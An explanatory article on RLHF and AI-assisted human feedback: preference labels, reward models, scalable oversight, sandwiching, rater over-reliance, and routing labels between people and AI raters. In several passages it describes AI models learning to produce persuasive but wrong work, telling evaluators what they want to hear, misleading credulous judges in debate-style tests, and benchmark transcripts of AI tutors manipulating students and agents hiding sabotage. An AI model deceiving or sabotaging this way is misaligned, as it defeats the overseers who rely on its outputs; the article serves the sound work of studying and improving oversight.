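# AI-assisted human feedback and selective labelling in the training of AI models

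## What human feedback is and why raters need help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a rule for a computer to check, such as whether an explanation is clear or an answer is helpful. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as models take on longer and more technical work. Since about 2016, researchers have therefore looked for ways to use AI to help people rate outputs, to rate outputs in their place, or to choose which ones people should look at.

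### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model for a short function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer has the model answer twice. Response A sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has even length. Response B is shorter and comes with a tidy explanation, but for lists of even length it returns the larger of the two middle numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of the correct median, 2.5.

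A rater, meaning a person or an AI model that judges a model's output, compares the two and picks A. The record of that choice is a preference label. It is a relative judgment: as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown, and a model can learn even from a pair in which both responses are wrong. (The other common form of feedback, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), is the rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge scores a response.)

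The developer collects thousands of preference labels and trains a reward model on them. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 0.77. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising a penalty of −log P for the response the rater chose. The penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A, and 1.46 if the rater overlooked the bug and chose B. With many labels on the pair, the difference settles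 at the value that matches the share of raters choosing each response. If 77 in 100 choose A, it settles at 1.2. If 60 in 100 miss the bug and choose B, B ends up with the higher score, and the formula cannot correct the error.

The last step trains the policy, the model whose outputs the raters judged. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. This lets a small number of human judgments support much more training. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives figures of roughly 50,000 human comparisons for 300,000 episodes of training for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The danger is over-optimisation, in which the policy is trained so hard against the reward model that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

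Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by a constant. The ratio is the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability a frozen earlier copy of the policy gives it. Fitting the same logistic formula to the labels then raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Both approaches are in current use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data with fewer labels, uses Bradley–Terry for its reward models and DPO for fine-tuning.

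### Where unaided rating breaks down

A programmer who thinks of trying an even-length list will find the median bug in a minute, but the same bug is harder to find in a large codebase. When OpenAI introduced its work on AI critiques in 2022, it argued that people cannot spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, and that models may then learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors raters systematically miss. This can happen without ill intent, because training removes the errors that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. It also rewards missed errors when they come with shorter or more confident prose.

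A model can become more persuasive without becoming more correct. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Some experimental evidence also suggests that training can make outputs harder to judge, even when the training signal is accurate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes an OpenAI experiment with grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model only for correct answers, then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. People's judgements became less accurate as training went on. The time limit was artificial, because the problems would have been too easy without it. The size of the effect therefore means little for professional raters who have more time, but its direction is still a concern.

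Leike also reports a test of whether a capable model can learn what its raters meant despite their mistakes, with a small model in the role of the human. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label fresh data, and trained a much larger model on the result. The large model clearly outperformed the small one on ordinary language tasks, but hardly did so at predicting which of two responses people prefer, which is the reward model's job. Leike takes this as some evidence that plain RLHF will not scale, but adds that the argument is by analogy, since people are not small models.

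Qualified raters can also be hard to find. By Lambert's account, companies that sell human labels cannot always find enough of them, and customers must book raters for mathematical reasoning or coding weeks ahead. A fairly small contract costs about half a million dollars and lasts about six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The work to be rated also keeps getting harder, and Leike (2023) observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people's ability to evaluate it reliably does not improve just because AI does.

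### Too many outputs, or too hard to judge

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing about rater assistance at Google DeepMind, prefer "amplified oversight". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two problems that scalable oversight covers: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some outputs are too complex for people to evaluate.

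Early discussion focused on the time that careful evaluation takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has that long to inspect every training example, so the robot must learn from quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. But a robot that learns only from these checks could do just as well by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes evaluating a small share of episodes in detail and using the results to learn which quick checks predict the outcome of a detailed evaluation. In one version, the system requests evaluations where it would learn most from them.

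Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) listed outputs that are too difficult for people to evaluate without help, whatever the budget: machine code, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear.

If there are too many outputs to rate, a developer can hire more raters, hand the easy items to AI, or label a sample. None of these is enough if the outputs are too hard to judge. Suppose again that each rater has a 60 percent chance of missing the median bug and choosing B. A majority vote among a hundred such raters will pick B about 97 times in 100. More labels average out the raters' random slips, but they also make the majority vote more likely to reflect an error that most raters share.

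### Where the idea of AI help came from

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for outputs that are too hard for people to judge unaided. The developer first uses ordinary human feedback to train an assistant on a task simple enough for people to judge. The assistant then helps people evaluate a second, more capable model, which can in turn help them evaluate a third. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each label is impractical, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Most educated people could tell whether an assistant had done any one of these tasks well.

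The scheme works only if each assistant's task is simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. The partial checks must also cover everything that matters, because the new model may do anything with an aspect that nobody assessed. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes grow or fade from one round to the next. In March 2022 Leike, by then at OpenAI, returned to the idea in a post on AI-assisted human feedback, where he argued for recursive reward modelling as the way to extend RLHF to tasks that are hard to evaluate.

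All of this rests on the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assumed this only for "many tasks", and noted as an exception that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to answering it, unless one also asks for an explanation. Leike makes the fullest case for the premise in an essay of December 2022. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His best evidence comes from academic reviewing. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours to review, yet two separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent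 of the time. But the committees still agreed more often than that, and reviewing took about a hundredth of the labour of writing.

The main objection is that people conclude checking is easy in general from selected examples, such as sudoku and mathematical proofs, where a solution is easy to check once someone has found it. In other cases, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. It is easier to write secure software than to establish that somebody else's is secure, especially if they may have hidden a flaw, because the reviewer has to search everywhere for a flaw that need only be in one place. Leike concedes much of this, including that outputs constructed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than honest ones, and that rewriting code from scratch could be easier than finding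 a hidden fault in it when it is too dangerous to run.

Defenders of the premise reply that a rater does not have to settle every case, and can reject whatever is not clearly right and ask for another version. The rater also does not have to find the flaw alone. Once an assistant suggests trying response B on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, anyone who knows what a median is can see that it fails. This is a good reply, but a strict rater will also reject correct work that the model cannot justify, and Leike admits that the loss might be substantial. It is still disputed whether there are serious flaws that people could not confirm even after someone had pointed them out. Few clear examples are known, but people would fail to notice such flaws anyway. It seems safest to treat the premise as a claim that developers have to test for each kind of work, and that is weakest where training has already favoured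 outputs that only look right.

### How far AI labels have replaced human ones

AI has taken over much of the rating, mostly because it is cheap. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on the later stages of training, Lambert says that AI feedback "became the default", and puts the cost of a human preference label at one to ten dollars or more, against less than a cent for an AI label. AI has largely replaced people in writing the example answers that models imitate early in training. For preference labels, academic studies find that AI does about as well as people, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The mix they use in their latest models is not publicly known. Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased.

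Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They used DPO to train three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, either on human preference data at an estimated $1.30 per example or on data generated and labelled by AI at one to two cents per example. On general helpfulness, models trained on AI data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, or about 10,000 examples, where it overtook the best AI result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up with AI data.

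An AI judge decided which responses were better in these comparisons. It agreed with two human annotators on 66 to 78 percent of a small sample, about as often as they agreed with each other, so the judge is probably not the study's main weakness. The tasks are a greater limitation, because ordinary people can rate chat answers and summaries of Reddit posts without help. The study is therefore relevant when there are too many outputs for people to label, but it does not settle who should label outputs that are too difficult for them.

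Anyone who sets up such a procedure has to make three decisions, one of which is who rates each output. Hybridization takes some labels from people and others from AI, depending on which is expected to be right on each item. The developer can estimate this by scoring both against trusted labels, which are carefully checked answers that count as correct (some papers call them golden labels). Developers hope for complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. A possible side effect is partitioned feedback, in which the source of the label depends on the kind of input.

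Developers also decide what help human raters get. Rater assistance gives raters AI-generated material, such as critiques or evidence, but leaves the verdict to them. Its characteristic failure is over-reliance, where raters follow the assistant and make errors they would not have made alone.

Developers must also decide which outputs receive human labels. In selective labelling, people label only the outputs that a rule selects, such as those on which an AI rater had low confidence, so the labelled outputs are not a random sample of what the model produces. The labels may also be clustered feedback, meaning that they share an annotator, a prompt, a conversation or a user group. A thousand clustered labels carry less information than a thousand independent ones.

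## Testing whether a rating procedure gives correct labels

To find out whether AI help improves labels, a developer has to compare the labels with answers worked out independently. The developer should build this test set before introducing the AI. Once raters have used an assistant for a month, it is hard to tell how well they would have done without it, and experts who have seen the AI's verdicts may no longer give independent ones.

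### Building the test set

The items should be a random sample of what the policy produces for users. Hand-picked tricky cases will overstate how often the AI is wrong, and most of the measures below depend on that rate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) drew its 1,918 test sentences from a realistic range of responses by Google's Gemini models. If an important kind of item is rare, the developer can include more of it and give each of those items less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

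Each item then needs a trusted label. For the median function, somebody can run both responses on a few lists of even length. Without such a check, the label has to come from people with more time or knowledge than the raters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had specialists write or verify questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and adapted existing questions so that participants could not look up the answers word for word. Some trusted labels will still be wrong. If 5 percent are, a flawless procedure scores about 95 percent, and a gain of a point or two may only reflect those errors. Having a second expert review disputed items helps, as long as the expert also reviews some undisputed ones, because otherwise the corrections can only favour the procedure that raised the dispute.

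Many procedures have a setting to choose, such as the level of AI confidence below which a person rates the item. The developer should choose it on one set of items and test the procedure on another, because the best of a hundred settings will score well partly by luck. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues chose their settings on 40 percent of the items and tested on the other 60 percent. Jain and colleagues chose theirs on the same items they used to report results, so their gain of 1.6 percentage points over AI alone is probably a little too high.

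### Sandwiching

A developer whose experts could do the rating themselves may still test ordinary raters against expert labels, as practice for work that no expert can judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result. If a method works, non-experts should be able to use it correctly at the first attempt, without anyone telling them whether they succeeded.

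In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other, QuALITY, asked about a roughly 5,000-word story, and participants had five minutes, which was not enough time to read it. Five people per task answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 without it. The researchers left out one person per task who did far better alone than the other four, and better than the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its majority votes give more weight to confident answers.

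| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Majority of four people | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Majority of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from four people per task and a model from 2022, but they did show that such experiments were feasible. On the exam questions, the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54 to 80 percent, but when the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible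 if the answer were unknown.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. That may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations. But it also fits a simple habit of answering from one's own knowledge when possible and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This habit raises accuracy even if participants can't spot the model's errors, and it helps less as models become able to answer whatever their raters can.

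### Which baselines to beat

A test should report, on comparable items, at least the accuracy of one unaided person, a majority vote of several unaided people, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The majority vote matters because a developer could spend the money for an AI assistant on more raters instead. In Bowman and colleagues' exam task, letting four people vote added almost nine percentage points without any AI. The accuracy of the AI alone should also be measured fairly. One person with the model scores 18 points higher than the model asked directly, but 10 points higher than the best of 20 attempts by the model.

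People who rate with an AI's help can do better than unaided people and still be less accurate than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions with two possible answers before and after talking to an AI model, and told them that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. The model's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so people would have done better to accept them all. In a second study, 106 freelancers researched each question online for about twenty minutes and were right 73 to 74 percent of the time, while the AI answers they were checking were again 75 percent correct.

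Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

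Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy and the interface the same across different tasks. People alone scored 55 percent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73 percent, and the two together scored 69 percent. When the task was classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, AI assistance may work less well where raters are weak, which is where developers most want it.

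Results varied widely between experiments, and the averages come from older AI systems. According to Recchia and colleagues, the overall loss disappears if only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. Among results where people saw AI explanations, the effect was positive with such feedback (0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero) and clearly negative without it (−0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, it seems sensible to test raters under the conditions they will work in. If they will get regular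 feedback on items with trusted labels, they should also get it before the test, on separate items.

A developer may have legal or safety reasons to keep people involved even when AI alone scores higher. Those reasons are then the justification for the procedure, and the developer should report how much accuracy is lost by keeping people involved.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A developer cannot tell from overall accuracy why a human-AI combination falls short. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They found only 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, and no consensus on how to do it. Many other studies report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. A rater who accepts everything gets a perfect score on both measures,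 so neither is enough. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point and notes that researchers often measure reliance separately on good and bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect advice 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those rates still count cases in which the rater would have been wrong anyway. To exclude them, the rater has to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

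- Relative AI reliance: of the items where the rater was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the rater ends up right. A low value means under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance: of the items where the rater was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the rater stays right. A low value means over-reliance.

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 items. The rater and the AI are both right on 680 and both wrong on 60. Only the AI is right on 200, and only the rater is right on the other 60. The rater alone scores 74 percent and the AI alone 88 percent. With the AI's advice, the rater switches to the AI's correct answer on 150 of the 200 (relative AI reliance of 0.75) and keeps their own correct answer on 30 of the 60 (relative self-reliance of 0.5). If nothing else changes, the final score is 680 + 150 + 30 = 860, or 86 percent. This is 12 points better than the rater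 alone but 2 points worse than the AI alone, because the rater rejected 50 of the AI's correct answers and avoided only 30 of its errors. The assisted rater beats the AI only if the errors avoided outnumber the correct answers rejected.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output can make them less inclined to follow it, so the test may understate over-reliance in a procedure that skips this step. An alternative, which Jain and colleagues used to measure over-reliance, is to give the same items to separate groups with and without assistance and compare their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong.

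### How many items a comparison needs

Gains over a good AI rater are often small, and small test sets cannot detect them. The most efficient design applies both procedures to the same items. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let d be the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right, and let the gain be the difference in accuracy. The number of items needed is then roughly:

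n ≈ 7.84 × d / gain²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

Jain and colleagues found a gain of 1.6 points, or 0.016. If d is 6 percent, n for a gain of that size is 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.000256, or about 1,840 items. The new procedure would correct about 70 of the old one's errors and introduce about 40 of its own. If the developer instead used separate items for each procedure, and accuracies were near 88 percent, each would need about 6,200 items. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 0.4 points, for which n is about 24,500 if d is 5 percent. Their test had 952 items, so the gain amounts to about four items and could easily be chance.

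A result of "no significant difference" needs the same care. Recchia and colleagues planned their second study to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed an improvement of 2 points. The formula also assumes that items are independent, so the developer needs more items if many come from the same conversation.

### Does the procedure favour truthful answers?

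A rating procedure's accuracy on a test set depends on how honest the AI is during the test. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. Since the model they tried argued for the correct answer over 90 percent of the time when free to choose, this judge would look very accurate while providing no oversight. Training an AI on the judge's verdicts would reward it as much for lying as for telling the truth.

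Their alternative is the agent score difference. For each question, an AI argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in another. Each time, the judge estimates the probability that the AI's answer is correct, and the score is log(probability in the truthful run) − log(probability in the deceptive run). If the judge gives 0.8 in the truthful run and 0.6 in the deceptive run, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives the same probability in both runs, so the score is zero.

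Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as judge and a variant of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, scored about 1.4. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading one AI's argument. When the judge could question a single AI adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so the conversation mostly helped the adviser mislead the judge. The experiment was small and used one weak judge, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to. The measure is still worth adding to an accuracy test when the labels will train a model, because training rewards the model for fooling a credulous judge.

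### When there are no trusted labels

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that moral and personal questions may have no single correct answer, and cites evidence that AI advice influences people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent. Sandwiching does not fit such questions well, because crowd workers and moral philosophers could disagree about whether a response on assisted dying was too permissive without either group being mistaken. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, but that does not help if the assistant has changed the preferences it was supposed to record.

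A developer can test how much labels depend on the assistant by having three groups of raters judge the same pairs of responses. One group gets an assistant that argues for response A, another gets one that argues for response B, and the third gets no help. If 50 percent of unaided raters choose A, but 80 percent do with the first assistant and 30 percent with the second, the labels depend heavily on the assistant. The developer can also ask raters to judge some pairs again a week later, after reading the best case for the response they rejected, to see which verdicts they keep.

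Many moral questions have factual parts, such as whether a response describes the law correctly, and the developer can score raters' answers to those parts against trusted labels. For the other parts, the best available reference is probably how the people the model will serve judge them without AI help. If those people split 60 to 40 and assisted raters split 95 to 5, the developer should find out what caused the difference before training on the labels.

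## Dividing the rating between humans and AI

An AI rater can be more accurate than people overall but less accurate on some items. In hybridization, if the developer can identify those items in advance, people rate them and the AI rates the rest, with neither seeing the other's ratings. The aim is to get the most accurate label for each item, which may require a different division of work than getting the labels that most improve the policy.

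### Routing by confidence

The usual signal for dividing the work is the AI rater's own confidence. The developer needs a set of items with both trusted labels and human ratings, and then takes these steps:

1. Have the AI rater judge each item many times. Jain and colleagues, whose raters decided whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, drew 50 samples per sentence and kept those in the right format, about 33 on average.
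2. Take the most common verdict as the AI's rating.
3. Use the share of samples with that verdict as the confidence. With two possible verdicts, it lies between 0.5 and 1.
4. Calibrate the confidence against the trusted labels. If the AI is right on only 70 percent of the items where its samples agree 80 percent of the time, replace 0.8 with 0.7.
5. On one part of the set, work out the combined accuracy at each possible threshold and keep the best threshold.
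6. Measure the accuracy at that threshold on the rest of the set. In use, accept the AI's rating above the threshold and send everything else to people.

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem as selective prediction and as learning to defer. In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough, and the method doesn't specify what happens to the other items. Learning to defer also takes into account how accurate the person is. The ideal rule sends an item to a person only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it. If the AI has a 60 percent chance of being right and people get such items right half the time, the AI should rate the item. Jain and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning to defer treat human accuracy as fixed, although people improve with practice.

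The weak point of the procedure is step 3, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 model answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. These models are from 2025, so the error rates are out of date, but a developer can easily check how often a current rater is wrong when its verdicts are nearly unanimous.

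Calibration lowers inflated confidence, but it can't separate right ratings from wrong ones if the AI is equally confident in both. If the AI gives every item a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 70 percent of them, lowering the confidence to 0.7 calibrates it perfectly, yet any threshold will still send either all the items to people or none. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right ratings from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct rating has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

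*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer sets a limit on how often the AI may disagree with the human majority on the items it keeps, and an acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. Both might be 10 percent. The developer then starts at the highest threshold and works down, counting the disagreements at each one and calculating an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. When the bound exceeds the limit, the developer stops and uses the previous threshold. Suppose that at one threshold the AI keeps 200 items and disagrees with people on 12. The observed rate is 6 percent and the upper bound is about 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, the AI keeps 260 items and disagrees on 20. The observed rate is only 7.7 percent, but the upper bound is about 10.3 percent, so the developer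 uses the earlier threshold.

On a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement with people, this method met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, and the AI judges rated 55.7 percent of the items. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate and setting the threshold at 0.9 met the target in only 42 percent of splits. The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the calibration items. Agreement with people is also the wrong target when the AI is the better rater, in which case the developer can use trusted labels instead of the human majority.

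### Where the gain comes from

Let q be the share of items that go to people, and let h and a be the accuracy of people and of the AI on that share. If the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps is k, the AI alone scores (1 − q)k + qa, and the combination scores (1 − q)k + qh. Subtracting one from the other gives:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + q × (h − a)

The formula uses people's accuracy on the items given to them, not on the whole set. In Jain and colleagues' test, the majority vote of human raters scored 80.6 percent on all 1,918 sentences, and the AI scored 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people scored 71.3 percent and the AI 60.5 percent. So q is 280/1,918, or 0.146, and h − a is 0.108. Their product, 0.016, is the gain in accuracy, from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

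The AI's confidence was useful because the AI's accuracy fell much more than people's on the sentences it was unsure about. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92 percent of the time and people about 82 percent. When the AI was unsure, its accuracy was more than 30 points lower, while people's was only about 11 points lower. If people had found the same sentences as hard as the AI did, dividing the rating between them would have gained nothing.

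The choice of threshold also matters, because combined accuracy was higher than the AI's only at thresholds below 0.74. At 0.75, people would have rated 611 sentences, including many on which the AI was more accurate. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 using the test data, so the combined accuracy they report is probably slightly too high.

The gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 more correct labels. Each of the 280 sentences had 5.5 human ratings on average, and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so the rating took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct label. Using one rater per sentence would take less time, but individual raters in a later round scored only about 67 percent on these sentences. That lower accuracy would reduce the gain to about one point, according to the formula.

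Better raters increase combined accuracy. When the same pool of raters had more practice, individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and combined accuracy reached 90.3 percent without any AI assistance. This implies the majority vote was right on about 78 percent of the doubtful sentences. Bonuses had a smaller effect. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy, but unassisted accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

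### Why the gain nearly disappeared on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested hybridization on 1,886 items from nine sources, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI rater. They left out one source because the AI was already right on 98.3 percent of its items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test items from the other eight, with the majority vote of three people as the human answer. The last column shows the results of a rule that uses the human answer only when human confidence is high and AI confidence is low.

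| Task | Test items | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need web search (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
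| Covert manipulation by an AI tutor (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Hidden sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| False claims by an AI assistant (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| All | 952 | 49.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

The overall gain of 0.4 points comes from three web-search questions and one science question. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent. The rule captured about a twentieth of the possible gain.

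One reason is that people had no advantage on the items where the AI was unsure. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test items, those with the lowest AI confidence in each source. People scored 35.2 percent on them and the AI 37.7 percent, so sending all of them to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. The 20 web-search questions in this group were an exception, with people answering nine correctly and the AI six. These questions are also the closest to Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, and the gain on them, 1.6 points, was about the same size as the gain there. Three extra correct answers are weak evidence, but people with a search engine can plausibly do well where an AI is unsure of a fact. When an AI is unsure about graduate-level chemistry, crowd workers will probably struggle too.

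The other reason is that the AI's confidence did little to predict some kinds of error. In the three deception tasks, raters read a transcript and decided whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, for instance, the AI tutor might be trying to get a student to click on a dubious link. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence on these transcripts, and every one had an AUROC of about 0.5, so using a confidence threshold to decide which items to send to people would be about the same as choosing them at random. On a mixed set of 191 items from all eight sources, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81.

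Both people and the AI struggled with the sabotage transcripts. The AI was right on 63 of the full set of 106, but 71 contained sabotage, so a rater who called every transcript suspicious would have beaten both. People and the AI disagreed on 60 percent of these transcripts, however, so one of them was right on most of the transcripts. In the tutor transcripts, people noticed attempts to draw out personal information, while the AI noticed suspicious links. A developer could perhaps route items by the type of threat instead of by confidence. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading a small number of disagreements after the fact, so the patterns would have to be tested on new transcripts.

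The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Both used crowd workers, but Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per item. They also trained their AI rater for fact-checking on examples written by skilled human raters, while GPT-5-mini is a general model. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

Much newer models than the two tested are now available. Jain and colleagues built their rater on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025. People will usually outperform a better AI rater on fewer items, but the outputs to be rated are also changing. A developer should therefore estimate q, h and a again for each new rater and each new kind of work, rather than assume that either study's gain will still apply.

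### Errors that AI raters share

Sending doubtful items to people does not correct errors the AI makes confidently. In Jain and colleagues' test, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280 that people rated, and the other 125 kept their wrong labels.

Such errors do more damage if the policy makes them too. Suppose the policy and the AI rater both learned from text that repeats the same false claim about a medicine. The policy writes the claim, the rater confidently marks it as accurate, and no person sees it. Training then rewards the policy for repeating it.

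Researchers have to account for two models' accuracy when testing whether the models share more errors than chance would produce. Two independent raters who are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no items will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two raters with the same accuracy agree on 94 percent, the excess is 12 points out of a possible 18, or 0.67. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to questions with several options, where two models can be wrong in different ways, and to the probabilities that models give each option.

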